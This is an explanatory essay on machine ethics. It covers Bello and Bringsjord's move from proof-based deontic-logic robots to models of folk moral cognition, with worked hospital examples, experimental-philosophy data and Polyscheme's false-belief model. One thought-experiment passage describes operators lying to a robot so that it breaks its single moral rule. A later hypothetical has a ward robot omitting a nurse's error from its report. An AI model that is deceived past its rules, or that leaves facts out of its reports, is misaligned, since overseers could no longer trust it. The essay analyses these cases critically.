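# Bello and Bringsjord's case for moral machines built on models of folk moral cognition

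## Machine ethics and the attempt to prove that robots act ethically

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act or judge. It concerns the conduct of the machine itself, whereas the older field of computer ethics concerns the conduct of people who use computers. Both philosophers and computer scientists work on machine ethics. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on the subject, with topics including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a mobile robot run on utilitarian principles, and the use of formal logic to make robots ethical (AAAI 2005).

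Two of that paper's three authors, Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, later took a quite different approach in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), where they asked machine ethicists to constrain their theories with evidence about how people actually make moral judgements. The earlier paper makes this proposal easier to assess, because it shows that Bello and Bringsjord had used the logical approach themselves.

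An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to make moral judgements or act on them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 such systems, starts from a much-cited scale with four levels. At the lowest level, a machine has moral effects merely by doing its job, as an assembly robot does when it replaces a worker. An autopilot is at the second level because its designers had to make it safe, though nothing in its program refers to right or wrong. At the third level, "explicit" ethical agents use moral knowledge or reasoning to reach decisions. Only humans have so far reached the highest level, full ethical agency. Bello and Bringsjord's robots are explicit ethical agents.

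In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen distinguish top-down and bottom-up ways of building an artificial moral agent. A top-down designer picks a moral theory or code, works out what computing it would require, and programs the machine to follow it. A bottom-up designer uses learning or simulated evolution to shape the machine's behaviour towards some standard, even if nobody has written that standard out as a theory. Wallach and his co-authors class Bringsjord and Bello's early work as top-down, alongside attempts to program Kant's categorical imperative and Asimov's laws.

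A top-down designer needs a source for the machine's ethical code, and moral philosophy was the obvious one. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, warned that people are not experts in ethics just because they make ethical decisions every day, and said that AI researchers should respect ethicists' expertise.

Bringsjord works in the departments of cognitive science and computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. Their 2006 paper lists Bello at the same Rensselaer laboratory. By 2007 Bello was at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The 2013 paper builds on a computer model from that year of mindreading (attributing beliefs and desires to someone to predict or explain behaviour). By 2010 he was at the Office of Naval Research, where he later oversaw a university grant on moral competence in robots, according to Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right From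 Wrong*. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) lists him at the Naval Research Laboratory. Much of this history involves military funding, and the 2006 paper mentions battlefield robots as well as hospital ones.

### Writing a moral code in logic

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) worried that hospitals and armies would soon give robots tasks in which a wrong act could kill, and asked how anyone could know in advance that the robots would behave ethically. They proposed letting a robot perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic (a formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition) chosen by people. This approach is called logicist machine ethics.

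Human overseers first select an ethical code. It may be utilitarian, Kantian, or a blend, such as a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a strict prohibition on mercy killing, and it may include rules that ethicists have drawn up for one hospital. Logicians then translate the code into formulas and add non-ethical vocabulary (patient, medication, surgical procedure), general truths about time and action, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan. Next, programmers implement the logic's rules of inference on a computer. The robot may take a meaningful action only with a proof that the action is at least permissible, and it must also do what the code makes obligatory, so far as obligations do not conflict. If the automatic methods reach no verdict, the robot stops and people take over the reasoning.

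The authors chose natural deduction so that people could read the proofs. In this style of proof, one makes a supposition, draws out its consequences and then discharges it, much as mathematicians do on paper. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose output hardly anyone can follow.

In standard deontic logic, ought(P) stands for "it ought to be the case that P". Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, give the usual reading in terms of possible worlds. P is obligatory if it holds in every world that can be reached from the present one, and permitted if it holds in at least one of them. Two axioms do most of the work:

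- ought(P → Q) → (ought(P) → ought(Q))
- ought(P) → ¬ought(¬P)

Under the first principle, Q is obligatory if both P and "if P then Q" are obligatory. Under the second, P and its opposite cannot both be obligatory.

A formula such as "It ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" doesn't specify who has the duty, so it is no use for governing robots. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore adopted John Horty's logic, in which ought(R, P) means that agent R ought to see to it that P, and does(R, P) means that R does see to it. This logic belongs to a family called STIT, for "seeing to it that". *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) illustrates the idea with a concert. By going, I rule out every future in which I stayed at home, but I do not settle whether my friends come too.

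Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello professed no preference among moral theories in 2006, yet Horty's logic defines obligation by a utilitarian comparison of choices. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified the 2005 system as ethically "ambiguous", noting the utility function inside its models. The conflict is probably less serious than it looks, since Lyon and van Berkel report that the logic can be restated in an equivalent form without utilities.

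This approach was partly implemented on a computer. In the 2005 symposium paper *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded rules of inference for Horty's logic in Athena, a system for writing proofs that the computer then checks. Lyon and van Berkel call this "an important first step" but note that an automatic search for a proof was not guaranteed to end, that the system did not construct explicit proofs by itself, and that it gave no explanation when a search failed. A search that never ends is a serious defect for a robot that may act only on a proof. Lyon and van Berkel's own 2024 algorithm always stops and returns either a proof or a counter-model, which is a situation in which the formula is false. Work on these logics continues, and *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) still cites the 2005 paper.

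The best argument for this effort concerns trust. Engineers can test a robot on many cases, but it may pass them all and still fail the next one. A proof covers every case in which its premises hold. Bringsjord and colleagues add that ethicists already state principles in sentences and argue from them, so logic stays close to the form of moral theories. In the paper they allowed that some other approach might succeed. Bringsjord (2006) was less guarded in a set of slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, writing that "Enumerative induction will get us killed." The demand for proof was stricter than usual practice in the field. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that over half of the work they surveyed offered only an informal evaluation or none.

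### Two robots in an intensive care unit

The worked example in the 2006 paper takes place in a hospital in 2020. Two robots are on duty overnight. R1 looks after H1, a patient on life support who should come off it gradually as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but has severe pain that only a very expensive drug controls.

R1 can perform *term*, which ends H1's life support without authorisation so that her organs may save five people on waiting lists. R2 can perform *delay*, which holds back H2's painkiller to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues set out four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and binds R2, and O* extends it to R1.

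| Code | In words | In symbols | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end life support | J → ought(R1, term) | No |
| J* | J holds, and R2 ought to delay the drug | J* → J, and J* → ought(R2, delay) | No |
| O | R2 ought not to delay the drug | O → ought(R2, ¬delay) | No |
| O* | O holds, and R1 ought not to end life support | O* → O, and O* → ought(R1, ¬term) | Yes |

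They also rank the four possible outcomes. If H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug, the outcome is (+!!), the best. If H1 lives and H2 goes without the drug, the outcome is (−), bad but not very bad. If H1 dies and H2 gets the drug, it is (−!), and if both patients come to harm, it is (−!!). They deliberately avoid numbers so that the ranking does not presuppose utilitarian arithmetic.

The proof also needs the premise that the robots do what they are obligated to do. The authors state this premise for what they call stringent obligations, where a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, and they treat the obligations in the codes as stringent.

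Suppose that O* is in force. O* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the drug. O* also directly obligates R1 not to end life support. Since the robots meet their obligations, does(R1, ¬term) and does(R2, ¬delay) both hold, and (+!!), the best outcome, follows. Under O alone, (+!!) can't be derived. R2 delivers the drug, but R1 has no obligation and could end life support without violating the code. J fails because it has R1 end life support. Under J* both robots do harm, and the same steps of reasoning lead to the worst outcome.

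The overseers assume each code in turn, have the machine check whether (+!!) can be proved, and install the code for which it can. Others have since rerun the example with different tools. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) reports the same negative result for J, J* and O, and *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) applies Hyper, a fast general-purpose prover, to ethical codes for robots.

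### What a proof secures

The "yes" beside O* means that if this code is in force and the robots comply with it, the best outcome comes about. Checking a code this way is useful because an engineer who had installed O, mistakenly thinking it humane enough, would learn from the failed proof, before anyone died, that O leaves H1 unprotected.

The logic does not determine whether O* is a better code than J*. A robot under J* could switch off H1's life support with a valid proof that it was permitted to. The ranking of outcomes distinguishes the codes, and people wrote that ranking in at the start. The authors openly leave the choice of code to the overseers. They say that where nobody can state a robot's code in clear English, their approach is "impotent" and nobody should deploy that robot in life-or-death situations.

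They name other difficulties themselves. One is that people will break the rules even if robots never do, and standard deontic logic copes badly with broken rules. Their illustration is a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, recast in a hospital:

1. Jones ought to perform the surgery: ought(s).
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will: ought(s → t).
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he will: ¬s → ought(¬t).
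4. He does not perform it: ¬s.

The situation is ordinary and must have occurred many times. Yet lines 1 and 2, with the first axiom above, give ought(t), while lines 3 and 4 give ought(¬t). The second axiom forbids having both, so a robot reasoning in this logic would face a contradiction as soon as a surgeon failed to turn up. Logics that can handle duties arising from breaches of duty existed, and the authors were trying to adapt them.

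Speed was another difficulty. Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that a realistic system would need no more than four million formulas, and thought that the theorem provers of the time could handle that many. But speed doesn't depend only on the number of formulas. Lyon and van Berkel cite a result that deciding formulas of the underlying logic of agency is NEXPTIME-complete when there are several agents, so in the worst cases the computing time grows extremely fast with the length of the formula.

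A harder problem, recognizing humans and predicting injuries, lies outside the logic. A footnote in the 2006 paper shows how part of Asimov's First Law might be written as a formula: for any robot x, any human y and any state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. A prover can derive a great deal from that formula, but only after something else has determined that the shape on the bed is a human and that what is about to happen would injure her.

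Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, made a version of this objection that applies even if the robot's ethical reasoning is perfect. He argued that the robot must still translate sensor data and what people tell it into terms its ethical reasoner can use, and that if this translation goes wrong, the robot will act wrongly. To isolate this problem, he imagined a robot with a single moral rule, which forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. Ethical reasoning with one rule is trivial, so every failure must come from somewhere else.

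It is easy to find cases in which the first robot fails. It refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But if it is ordered to drive straight ahead while facing the red tower, it drives through the tower, because nobody has told it that driving forward can amount to knocking something down. Its designers can add that inference, but they would also have to account for towers hidden behind other towers and towers that topple onto their neighbours. A robot that checked every such possibility would never move. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. Wallach and colleagues think that every top-down theory runs into it.

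The operator then lies, saying that the sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and a robot that believes him knocks it down. The next model trusts its own sensors over the operator's word, so he says that the owner has given him the tower, and the robot knocks it down too. A third model stops believing anyone who has given an unethical order. It can't be fooled, but it is useless because it also disbelieves an honest user who has merely forgotten which tower is whose. These are thought experiments, and a better-designed robot might survive some of them. Still, they show that applying even one rule correctly can depend on what the person giving the order knows and wants. Briggs concluded that an ethical robot must be able to infer the beliefs and intentions of the people it works with. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) later used logic to address a related problem in *Automated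 argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, where an agent has to settle an ethical question on the basis of conflicting reports.

Bello had begun modelling mindreading before the 2013 paper *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, in which he and Bringsjord moved some way from their earlier position. In 2006 they had set out to build robots that would always act correctly by a chosen code, with proofs explained in ordinary English. In 2013 they wrote that they had no hope for machines that would both always do right, according to some general ethic, and explain themselves in a way a human partner could understand.

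## The argument for building on ordinary moral thinking

Bello and Bringsjord's pessimism in 2013 is one step in a longer argument, which they compress into a few sentences at the start of *On How to Build a Moral Machine*. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that makes moral judgements needs the concepts of free will, of a person, and of moral agency and patienthood.
2. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of these matters, and no agreement seems to be on its way.
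3. So there is no hope for a machine that both always does right and gives understandable explanations.
4. Moral intuitions about these matters involve folk concepts, meaning ideas such as blame, choice or self as people without special training use them. These concepts may depend on the human cognitive architecture, the way the parts of the mind work together.
5. So machine ethicists should constrain their theories with evidence on human moral cognition, and explore it through computational theories of that architecture instead of assuming a rational-actor model.

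The "so" in step 3 is an interpretation, because Bello and Bringsjord connect the disagreement and the pessimism only with "and". They also call their solution tentative.

Free will here means the control over one's choices that makes praise or blame fair. A moral agent can do wrong and be held responsible for it, while a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. Contributions to the journal issue that carried the paper differ on how these terms apply to machines. Guarini (2013), in *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work*, introduces one arguing that people should treat certain highly intelligent machines as neither agents nor patients, and another suggesting that some computers may be agents without being patients.

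A rational-actor model describes a person as an ideally consistent chooser who picks the best option by a fixed standard. A change in wording alone would not affect such a chooser, but it does affect people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Participants preferred the certain programme by three to one. Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain programme, and their preference was almost exactly the opposite.

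Folk concepts can also differ from what philosophers expect. Most philosophers had assumed that people decide whether an act was intentional before they decide whether it was wrong. Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme that he knows will harm the environment, saying he doesn't care about the harm. Of those who read this story, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little, 77 per cent said he did not help it intentionally. A plausible explanation is that moral judgement sometimes comes first and affects what people say about intention. A machine that always settled intention before blame would then disagree with many of the people around it.

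### Testing the steps

Step 1 is too broad. The hospital robots of 2006 could prove what they ought to do without any concept of free will. A robot needs that concept once it judges other people's conduct, because it has to distinguish someone who chose to do harm from someone who had no choice. The concept of patienthood is harder to do without, since even a robot with a single rule against causing injury has to know whom the rule protects.

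Disagreement among philosophers does not by itself favour folk concepts. A hospital could stipulate that staff are responsible for a harm if they knew of the danger or skipped a required check, without taking a position on the metaphysics of free will. Ordinary people disagree too. In *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, Nadelhoffer and Nahmias report studies in which participants read about people acting in a deterministic world, where earlier events fix everything that happens. Most participants, but not all, said that such people act of their own free will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are also more likely to hold someone in such a world responsible when the story vividly describes a terrible crime.

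A better reason for using folk concepts is that people have to understand the machine. Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, asks why anybody should care what philosophers do if they argue only about concepts they invented. People want to know whether they are responsible in the ordinary sense. If a robot reports that a nurse was "responsible" in a sense the hospital has stipulated, her colleagues will understand the word in its ordinary sense, which implies blame. The hospital could teach its staff the definition, but that takes effort, and patients' families still wouldn't know it.

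The pessimism in step 3 is about achieving correctness and explanation together. It leaves room for a machine that always acts correctly by some code but can't explain itself, and for one that explains itself well but sometimes acts wrongly. The two goals may conflict because a general ethic and ordinary moral thinking use different concepts. A utilitarian robot would treat both descriptions of the disease programmes alike, so it could not honestly appeal to a difference between saving people and letting them die. If it instead chose the way people do, it would share their inconsistency and break its own ethic.

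But people can understand a reason without accepting it. A nurse who rejects utilitarianism can still understand a robot's explanation that it held back a drug because the money would save more lives elsewhere. For step 3 to hold, "understandable" has to mean something closer to "recognisable as a good moral reason". Even then, disagreement among philosophers makes such a machine hard to design but doesn't show that it is impossible.

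The appeal to cognitive architecture in steps 4 and 5 has a practical advantage. A robot could use a table of survey results to look up what people think of Knobe's chairman, but not to predict what they would think about a case that no researcher had tried. With a theory of the process behind people's answers, it might be able to make that prediction. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias distinguish research into what ordinary people think from research into the psychological mechanisms that make them think it. Bello and Bringsjord's proposal belongs with the work on mechanisms, and they also require the theory to run as a computer program. They say only that folk concepts *might* depend on the architecture, and they test the idea on a single case, about the self and causal responsibility.

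### What a robot would have to do

Bello and Bringsjord's proposal could mean that a machine should predict people's moral judgements, that it should explain itself in their moral terms, or that it should judge as they do. An invented case shows how much these readings differ.

A nurse on a night ward gives a patient ten milligrams of a sedative, five times the prescribed dose, because the syringe is labelled two milligrams. The patient ends up in intensive care. A robot that keeps the ward's records can see the true dose in the pharmacy log and must report to the ward manager.

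If the robot only has to predict, it needs to work out how the manager will react. A report that opens with "the nurse gave five times the prescribed dose" will probably lead the manager to blame her, so the robot mentions the label first. To do this, it must track separately what was in the syringe, what the nurse believed was in it, and what the manager knows so far. It doesn't need any moral views of its own, so a hospital lawyer could use the same robot to shift the blame onto the nurse.

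Suppose the robot advises against disciplining the nurse, and the manager asks why. To explain itself in human moral terms, the robot has to talk about what she knew, what she meant to do, and whether she should have checked. These must also be its actual reasons. If it had instead compared the cost of replacing her with the risk of another error, an explanation that cited her honest mistake would be false.

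A robot that judges as people do has to reach its verdicts by something like the process people use, including any mistakes that process makes. A pharmacist who stopped double-checking labels to save time, knowing that this would harm patients and not caring, is in much the same position as Knobe's chairman. A predicting robot expects the manager to say that he harmed the patient intentionally. An explaining robot has to decide whether the word "intentionally" would give her a true picture of him. A robot that judges as people do would itself conclude that he did it intentionally. If he had instead known that the change would help patients, and had cared just as little, the robot would probably conclude that he had not helped them intentionally.

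Bello and Bringsjord's wording best fits an argument about explanation, because they want a human partner to be able to understand the machine. Guarini's reading also involves prediction. He reads them as arguing that machines will interact with us better if they understand how humans attribute causal responsibility. He also sees a philosophical aim in their work, which is to understand human ethical rationality in a more psychologically realistic way. But someone could share that aim without wanting machines to judge as people do.

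In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a set of slides from his time at the Office of Naval Research, Bello comes closer to asking for machines that judge as people do. He complains that existing systems, which formalise regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, lack anything like general moral competence or common sense. He wants research on moral emotions as well as moral reasoning. Yet much of the talk is about prediction and smoother cooperation. One slide describes Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. Bello asks what she believes, and whether a Black student in her class would trust her. A robot that took people at their word would misread Juliet. Bello does not propose anywhere in the slides that a robot should share the moral verdicts of the people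 it works with.

### Whether surveys reveal folk concepts

Much of the evidence about folk concepts comes from experimental philosophy. In *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen define the field by its use of empirical methods for philosophical purposes. Its practitioners usually study laypeople's judgements. Bello and Bringsjord cite a paper in which Kauppinen attacks this practice.

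Kauppinen argues that when a philosopher claims "we" would not call some act intentional, the claim is about what people would say if they were competent with the concept, considered the case in good conditions, and answered only on the basis of what the word means. He calls such answers robust intuitions and holds that surveys collect only surface intuitions, which the philosopher's claim does not predict. He compares this to how some people tend to forget to carry when they add large numbers, but still mean addition by "plus" and would accept the correction. Similarly, as Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested, people may call the chairman's harm intentional only because they want to blame him and feel that "not intentional" would let him off.

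Kauppinen also objects that survey answers are always mixed. Shaun Nichols asked students about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85 per cent said that he really does understand that it is wrong. If each answer reveals the respondent's own concept, then the minority has a different concept and the two groups aren't really disagreeing, which is absurd. If the answers don't reveal concepts, the survey can't show what the concept is. Going by the majority's answer doesn't solve the problem, because majorities can be mistaken. Kauppinen instead recommends dialogue, in which a philosopher offers people further cases, points out tensions between their answers and sees which answers they keep.

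Nadelhoffer and Nahmias reply that experimenters could hold such dialogues too, under controlled conditions and with many more people. They also describe experiments that tested Adams and Steadman's suggestion about blame. Participants first read drunk-driving cases, and nearly all of them judged that the driver was to blame for deaths he had not caused intentionally. This should have reminded them that they could blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional, but they still answered cases like his much as earlier participants had. The result counts against the suggestion, though Nadelhoffer and Nahmias do not consider the debate settled.

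How much Kauppinen's critique matters to machine ethics depends on the robot's task. He accepts that surface intuitions have causes, and says his argument doesn't bear on whether experimental psychology is possible. A robot that has to predict the ward manager's reaction needs to know her surface intuition, including any mistakes in it. But Kauppinen also notes that people are sometimes tempted to blame someone even though, on calm reflection, they would admit that nobody was at fault. A manager who has just heard about the overdose may feel that temptation. Anyone building a robot to judge as people do has to choose between her first verdict and her considered one, and quick surveys may supply only the first.

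### From how people judge to how anyone ought to judge

The main philosophical objection to using psychology in ethics is that how people judge does not show how anyone ought to judge. Even if every manager would blame the nurse after careful thought, she might not deserve it. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, raise this objection against machines that learn their values from human behaviour. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racism. A designer could get from how people judge to how machines ought to judge by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what, but would then have to justify that premise. Copying professional ethicists would not avoid the objection, since Kim and colleagues cite evidence that ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as other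 people's.

Bello and Bringsjord want constraints on theories "consistent with empirical data on human moral cognition". This is weaker than deriving morality from psychology, because a constraint can exclude some theories without proving any of the others. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias take a similar view of philosophy in general. They write that the theory that best fits ordinary beliefs and practices should have "squatters' rights" until someone shows that it is defective, but that the fit does not make it true. Evidence that people excuse harm done through a false belief would count against a design in which the robot could not represent the nurse's false belief, though it would not prove her innocent.

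This reply works, but it still needs a moral premise, because anyone who says that machines ought to meet a psychological constraint has to say why. Prediction needs no such premise, since a forecast of what the manager will think contains no "ought". Explanation needs only the premise that people should be able to understand the machines they work with, which few would deny. The case for a machine that judges as people do depends on the premise that ordinary moral judgements are roughly right, which psychological data can't establish.

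Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which moral theory supplies the principles and observation supplies the facts. From a principle they derive a "test proposition", something that must be true if a given plan of action is to be ethical. Machine learning or a survey can then help to find out whether it is true. Under their generalisation principle, the test proposition for an agent *a* is:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

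C stands for the agent's reasons and A for the action, and the double arrow means that the agent takes the reasons to justify the action. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while *a*'s reasons still held and *a* still acted on them. Kim and colleagues apply this to an ambulance driver who uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, emergency or not. If all ambulances did so, other drivers might stop giving way, and the siren would no longer save time. Evidence that most drivers would stop giving way counts against the plan.

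The same test applies to the invented ward. Suppose the robot plans to leave the nurse's error out of its report because the manager trusts its reports and won't look further. If every such robot did this, managers would presumably stop trusting them, so the plan fails the test. Facts about managers matter here, but their approval or disapproval does not settle whether the omission is right.

The hybrid keeps "is" and "ought" separate, but it still faces the disagreement from which Bello and Bringsjord started. Kim and colleagues do not defend their choice of principles, and many utilitarians would keep only the one about maximising utility. The hybrid also still needs the concepts in step 1. Another principle forbids interfering with other agents' ethical plans without their informed consent. For Kim and colleagues, an agent acts on reasons that it consciously uses to justify its choices,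 so somebody still has to tell the robot whether a three-year-old or a heavily sedated patient is an agent in that sense.

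## How the model explains judgements about who caused an act

Bello and Bringsjord tried out their proposal on one kind of ordinary judgement, whether a person caused something. They used a cognitive architecture, a computer program that implements a general theory of how the parts of the human mind work together. To make the program run, its builders have to settle details that a psychologist writing in prose can leave open, such as what form a belief takes or what happens when two beliefs conflict. Because the same architecture has to perform many tasks, they also have less freedom to invent a special mechanism for each new experiment.

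Bello and Bringsjord used Polyscheme, an architecture developed by Nicholas Cassimatis. In *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007), Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis used it to model how young children come to understand that other people can be mistaken. The model in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* adds a theory of psychological distance to that earlier model.

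### How Polyscheme represents a situation

Polyscheme consists of "specialists", separate processes that each store information in their own way. For example, one specialist applies if-then rules, while another tracks where things are. They exchange information through a single focus of attention, so what the program attends to affects what it infers. Bello and colleagues cite the Stroop effect in support of this design. People are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, which suggests that several mental processes run at once and interfere with each other.

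The specialists communicate in propositions, such as:

Location(cookie, jarA, t1, R)

This means that the cookie is in jar A at time t1 in world R. R is the real world as the program perceives it. Any other letter in the last slot stands for a simulated world, a set of propositions that the program treats as true in an imagined situation and keeps separate from R. An E in the time slot means "at all times".

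Each proposition carries two grades of evidence, one for it and one against it. The possible grades are certain, very likely, likely, maybe and unknown. The proposition that John likes Mary might start with "maybe" on both sides. If someone then finds a note in which John declares his affection, the evidence for it becomes certain and the evidence against it becomes unknown. Grades are useful because reasoning can continue when two propositions that are only likely conflict, whereas a flat contradiction can stop it.

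Bello and colleagues start from the idea that a fairly small set of general abilities, mostly those people need to deal with physical objects, could explain much of higher thought. To handle other minds, they give their program only three more abilities: following a line of sight, recognising a human agent, and making exceptions to the principle that two things are the same only if they share all their properties. The last lets the program suppose that it is somebody else.

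### Where Sue thinks the cookie is

Psychologists often test children's understanding of other minds with the false belief task. In the version by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate on the kitchen counter and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cabinet. Children then have to say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds typically choose the cabinet, where the chocolate is, while four-year-olds choose the counter.

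In the version for Polyscheme, Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside. The cookie then moves to jar B in full view of the program, which has five rules:

1. An agent with a line of sight to an object knows where it is.
2. An object in one place is not anywhere else.
3. An object will most probably be in the same place a moment later.
4. An agent with a line of sight to an object will most likely still have it a moment later.
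5. An agent who wants an object and knows where it is will reach for it there.

Once the program classifies Sue as an agent, it creates a simulated world w in which the following is true:

Same(self, Sue, E, w)

World w inherits what the program represents as true in the real world, at slightly reduced strength. At t1 the cookie is in jar A, in view of both the program and Sue, so w correctly places it there too. After Sue leaves, the cookie is moved to jar B. The program now has the proposition Location(cookie, jarB, t3, R), and w inherits it. The proposition doesn't indicate who has this information. If the program reads the cookie's location from w, it makes the same mistake as a three-year-old and answers that Sue thinks the cookie is in jar B.

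To get the right answer, the program must attend to Sue's line of sight. She last saw the cookie in jar A. Rule 3 implies that it is probably still there, and rule 2 then implies that it is not in jar B. The program therefore infers afresh that the cookie is in jar A in w.

The program acquires this habit of attention through its errors. Whenever it acts or predicts somebody's action, an associative learner records which propositions are true at the time. After several wrong predictions about Sue, the learner associates line of sight with error and adds it to a list of things to check. From then on, when a proposition about the program conflicts with one about Sue, attention shifts to the one about Sue. Bello and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds already have all the knowledge they need and lack only this habit. They suspect it develops late because children seldom have to keep track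 of their own line of sight and somebody else's at the same time.

In a rival model by Noah Goodman and colleagues, children have two theories. At first they assume that other people know whatever is true. After enough surprises, they come to prefer the second theory, that people know what they have been able to see. Bello and colleagues object that much younger children already seem to understand that seeing affects knowing.

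Bello and Guarini (2010), in *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, turned the procedure into a more general one. The program classifies something as an agent, simulates a world in which it is that agent, looks for differences between the two of them, overrides its own beliefs wherever it finds one, and then reasons on to a prediction. The rule for overriding is roughly that if something is true of the program but not of Sue, then in the world where the program is Sue, it stops being true of the program. The program can see into jar B and Sue can't, so the simulated self can't either:

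Sees(self, jarB, t3, w) ∧ ¬Sees(Sue, jarB, t3, w) → ¬Sees(self, jarB, t3, w)

This looks like a contradiction, since the rule starts from the premise that the self sees into jar B and concludes that it doesn't. Bello and Guarini avoid the contradiction by weakening inherited beliefs. A belief that was certain in the real world is only very likely in the simulated one, so it can be overridden.

The invented nurse who gave the wrong dose is a similar case. The program would start by assuming that she shares its belief that the syringe held ten milligrams. It would then have to change the amount she believes to two milligrams, because of the label she read.

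When the program simulates itself at the present moment, it finds no differences and its beliefs keep their full strength. Bello and Guarini use this to explain why people feel surer of their own current thoughts than of anyone else's. The program treats a past or future self much as it treats another person.

This work does not show a close fit with data. The 2007 program reproduces the change from the typical three-year-old's answer to the typical four-year-old's, but Bello and colleagues do not compare its output with the proportion of children who succeed at each age. They call their account a "plausible explanation", and Bello and Guarini call theirs a sketch. Bello's later model, in *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection*, is likewise meant to reproduce the "general pattern of results" in an experiment on how other people's beliefs affect one's own actions.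 Reproducing a change between two possible answers is a fairly easy test, which Goodman's quite different model also passes.

### Who made John's eye blink

The abstract of the 2013 paper doesn't name the experiment behind its case study on the self and causal responsibility. The likely source is a series of experiments on the same subject in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*. Knobe and Nichols gave people short stories about a man called John and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement about what caused what.

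| Story | Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| John's eye blinks because he wants to signal to a friend | John caused his eye to blink | 5.5 |
| John's eye blinks because he is startled and upset | John caused his eye to blink | 2.6 |
| John's hand trembles because he thought about asking for a promotion | John caused his hand to tremble | 3.76 |
| The same story | John's thoughts caused his hand to tremble | 5.8 |
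| A nerve disease makes John's arm twitch, and a glass crashes to the floor | John caused his arm to twitch | 2.0 |
| The same story | John caused the loud noise | 4.8 |

Being startled is a state of John's own mind, so if people thought of John as the sum of his mental states, they should have agreed that he caused the blink in both stories. Knobe and Nichols infer that people thought of him more narrowly, as an executive who considers his fears and wishes and then decides, much as a president hears advisers and may reject their advice. They contrast this with two broader conceptions of the self, one that includes all of a person's mental states and another that includes the whole body.

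The judgement about the crashing glass is harder to explain, because people say that John caused the noise but not the twitch that caused it. Knobe and Nichols answer that people have no fixed idea of what belongs to John. When asked about his arm, people look closely at one movement, and the diseased nerve seems to be something that happens to him. When asked about the noise, they consider the table, the glass and the floor as well, and the nerve seems to be part of John. Knobe and Nichols compare this with how people think about a corporation. Someone looking out over a city can easily say that certain buildings are part of Microsoft, but someone examining the bricks and mortar of one building may find it odd that a physical object could be part of a corporation.

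In their last study of this kind, a bee lands next to John, who is afraid of bees. His hand either withdraws, presumably by choice, or trembles. In some versions the movement also knocks over a glass of milk.

| | John caused his hand to move | John caused the milk to spill |
|---|---|---|
| His hand withdraws | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| His hand trembles | 3.95 | 5.48 |

As Knobe and Nichols predicted, whether John chose to move his hand or it trembled affected judgements about the hand much more than judgements about the milk. They slightly overstate the result when they report that people did not regard John as the cause of his trembling hand, since 3.95 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. Agreement that John was the cause also fell from 6.10 for withdrawing his hand to 4.95 for spilling milk by doing so, and a broader idea of John gives no reason for him to cause less. People may have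 been less willing to say he caused an accident than a movement he chose. The samples were small, with 30 to 43 people in each experiment, who were either philosophy students or visitors to a New York park.

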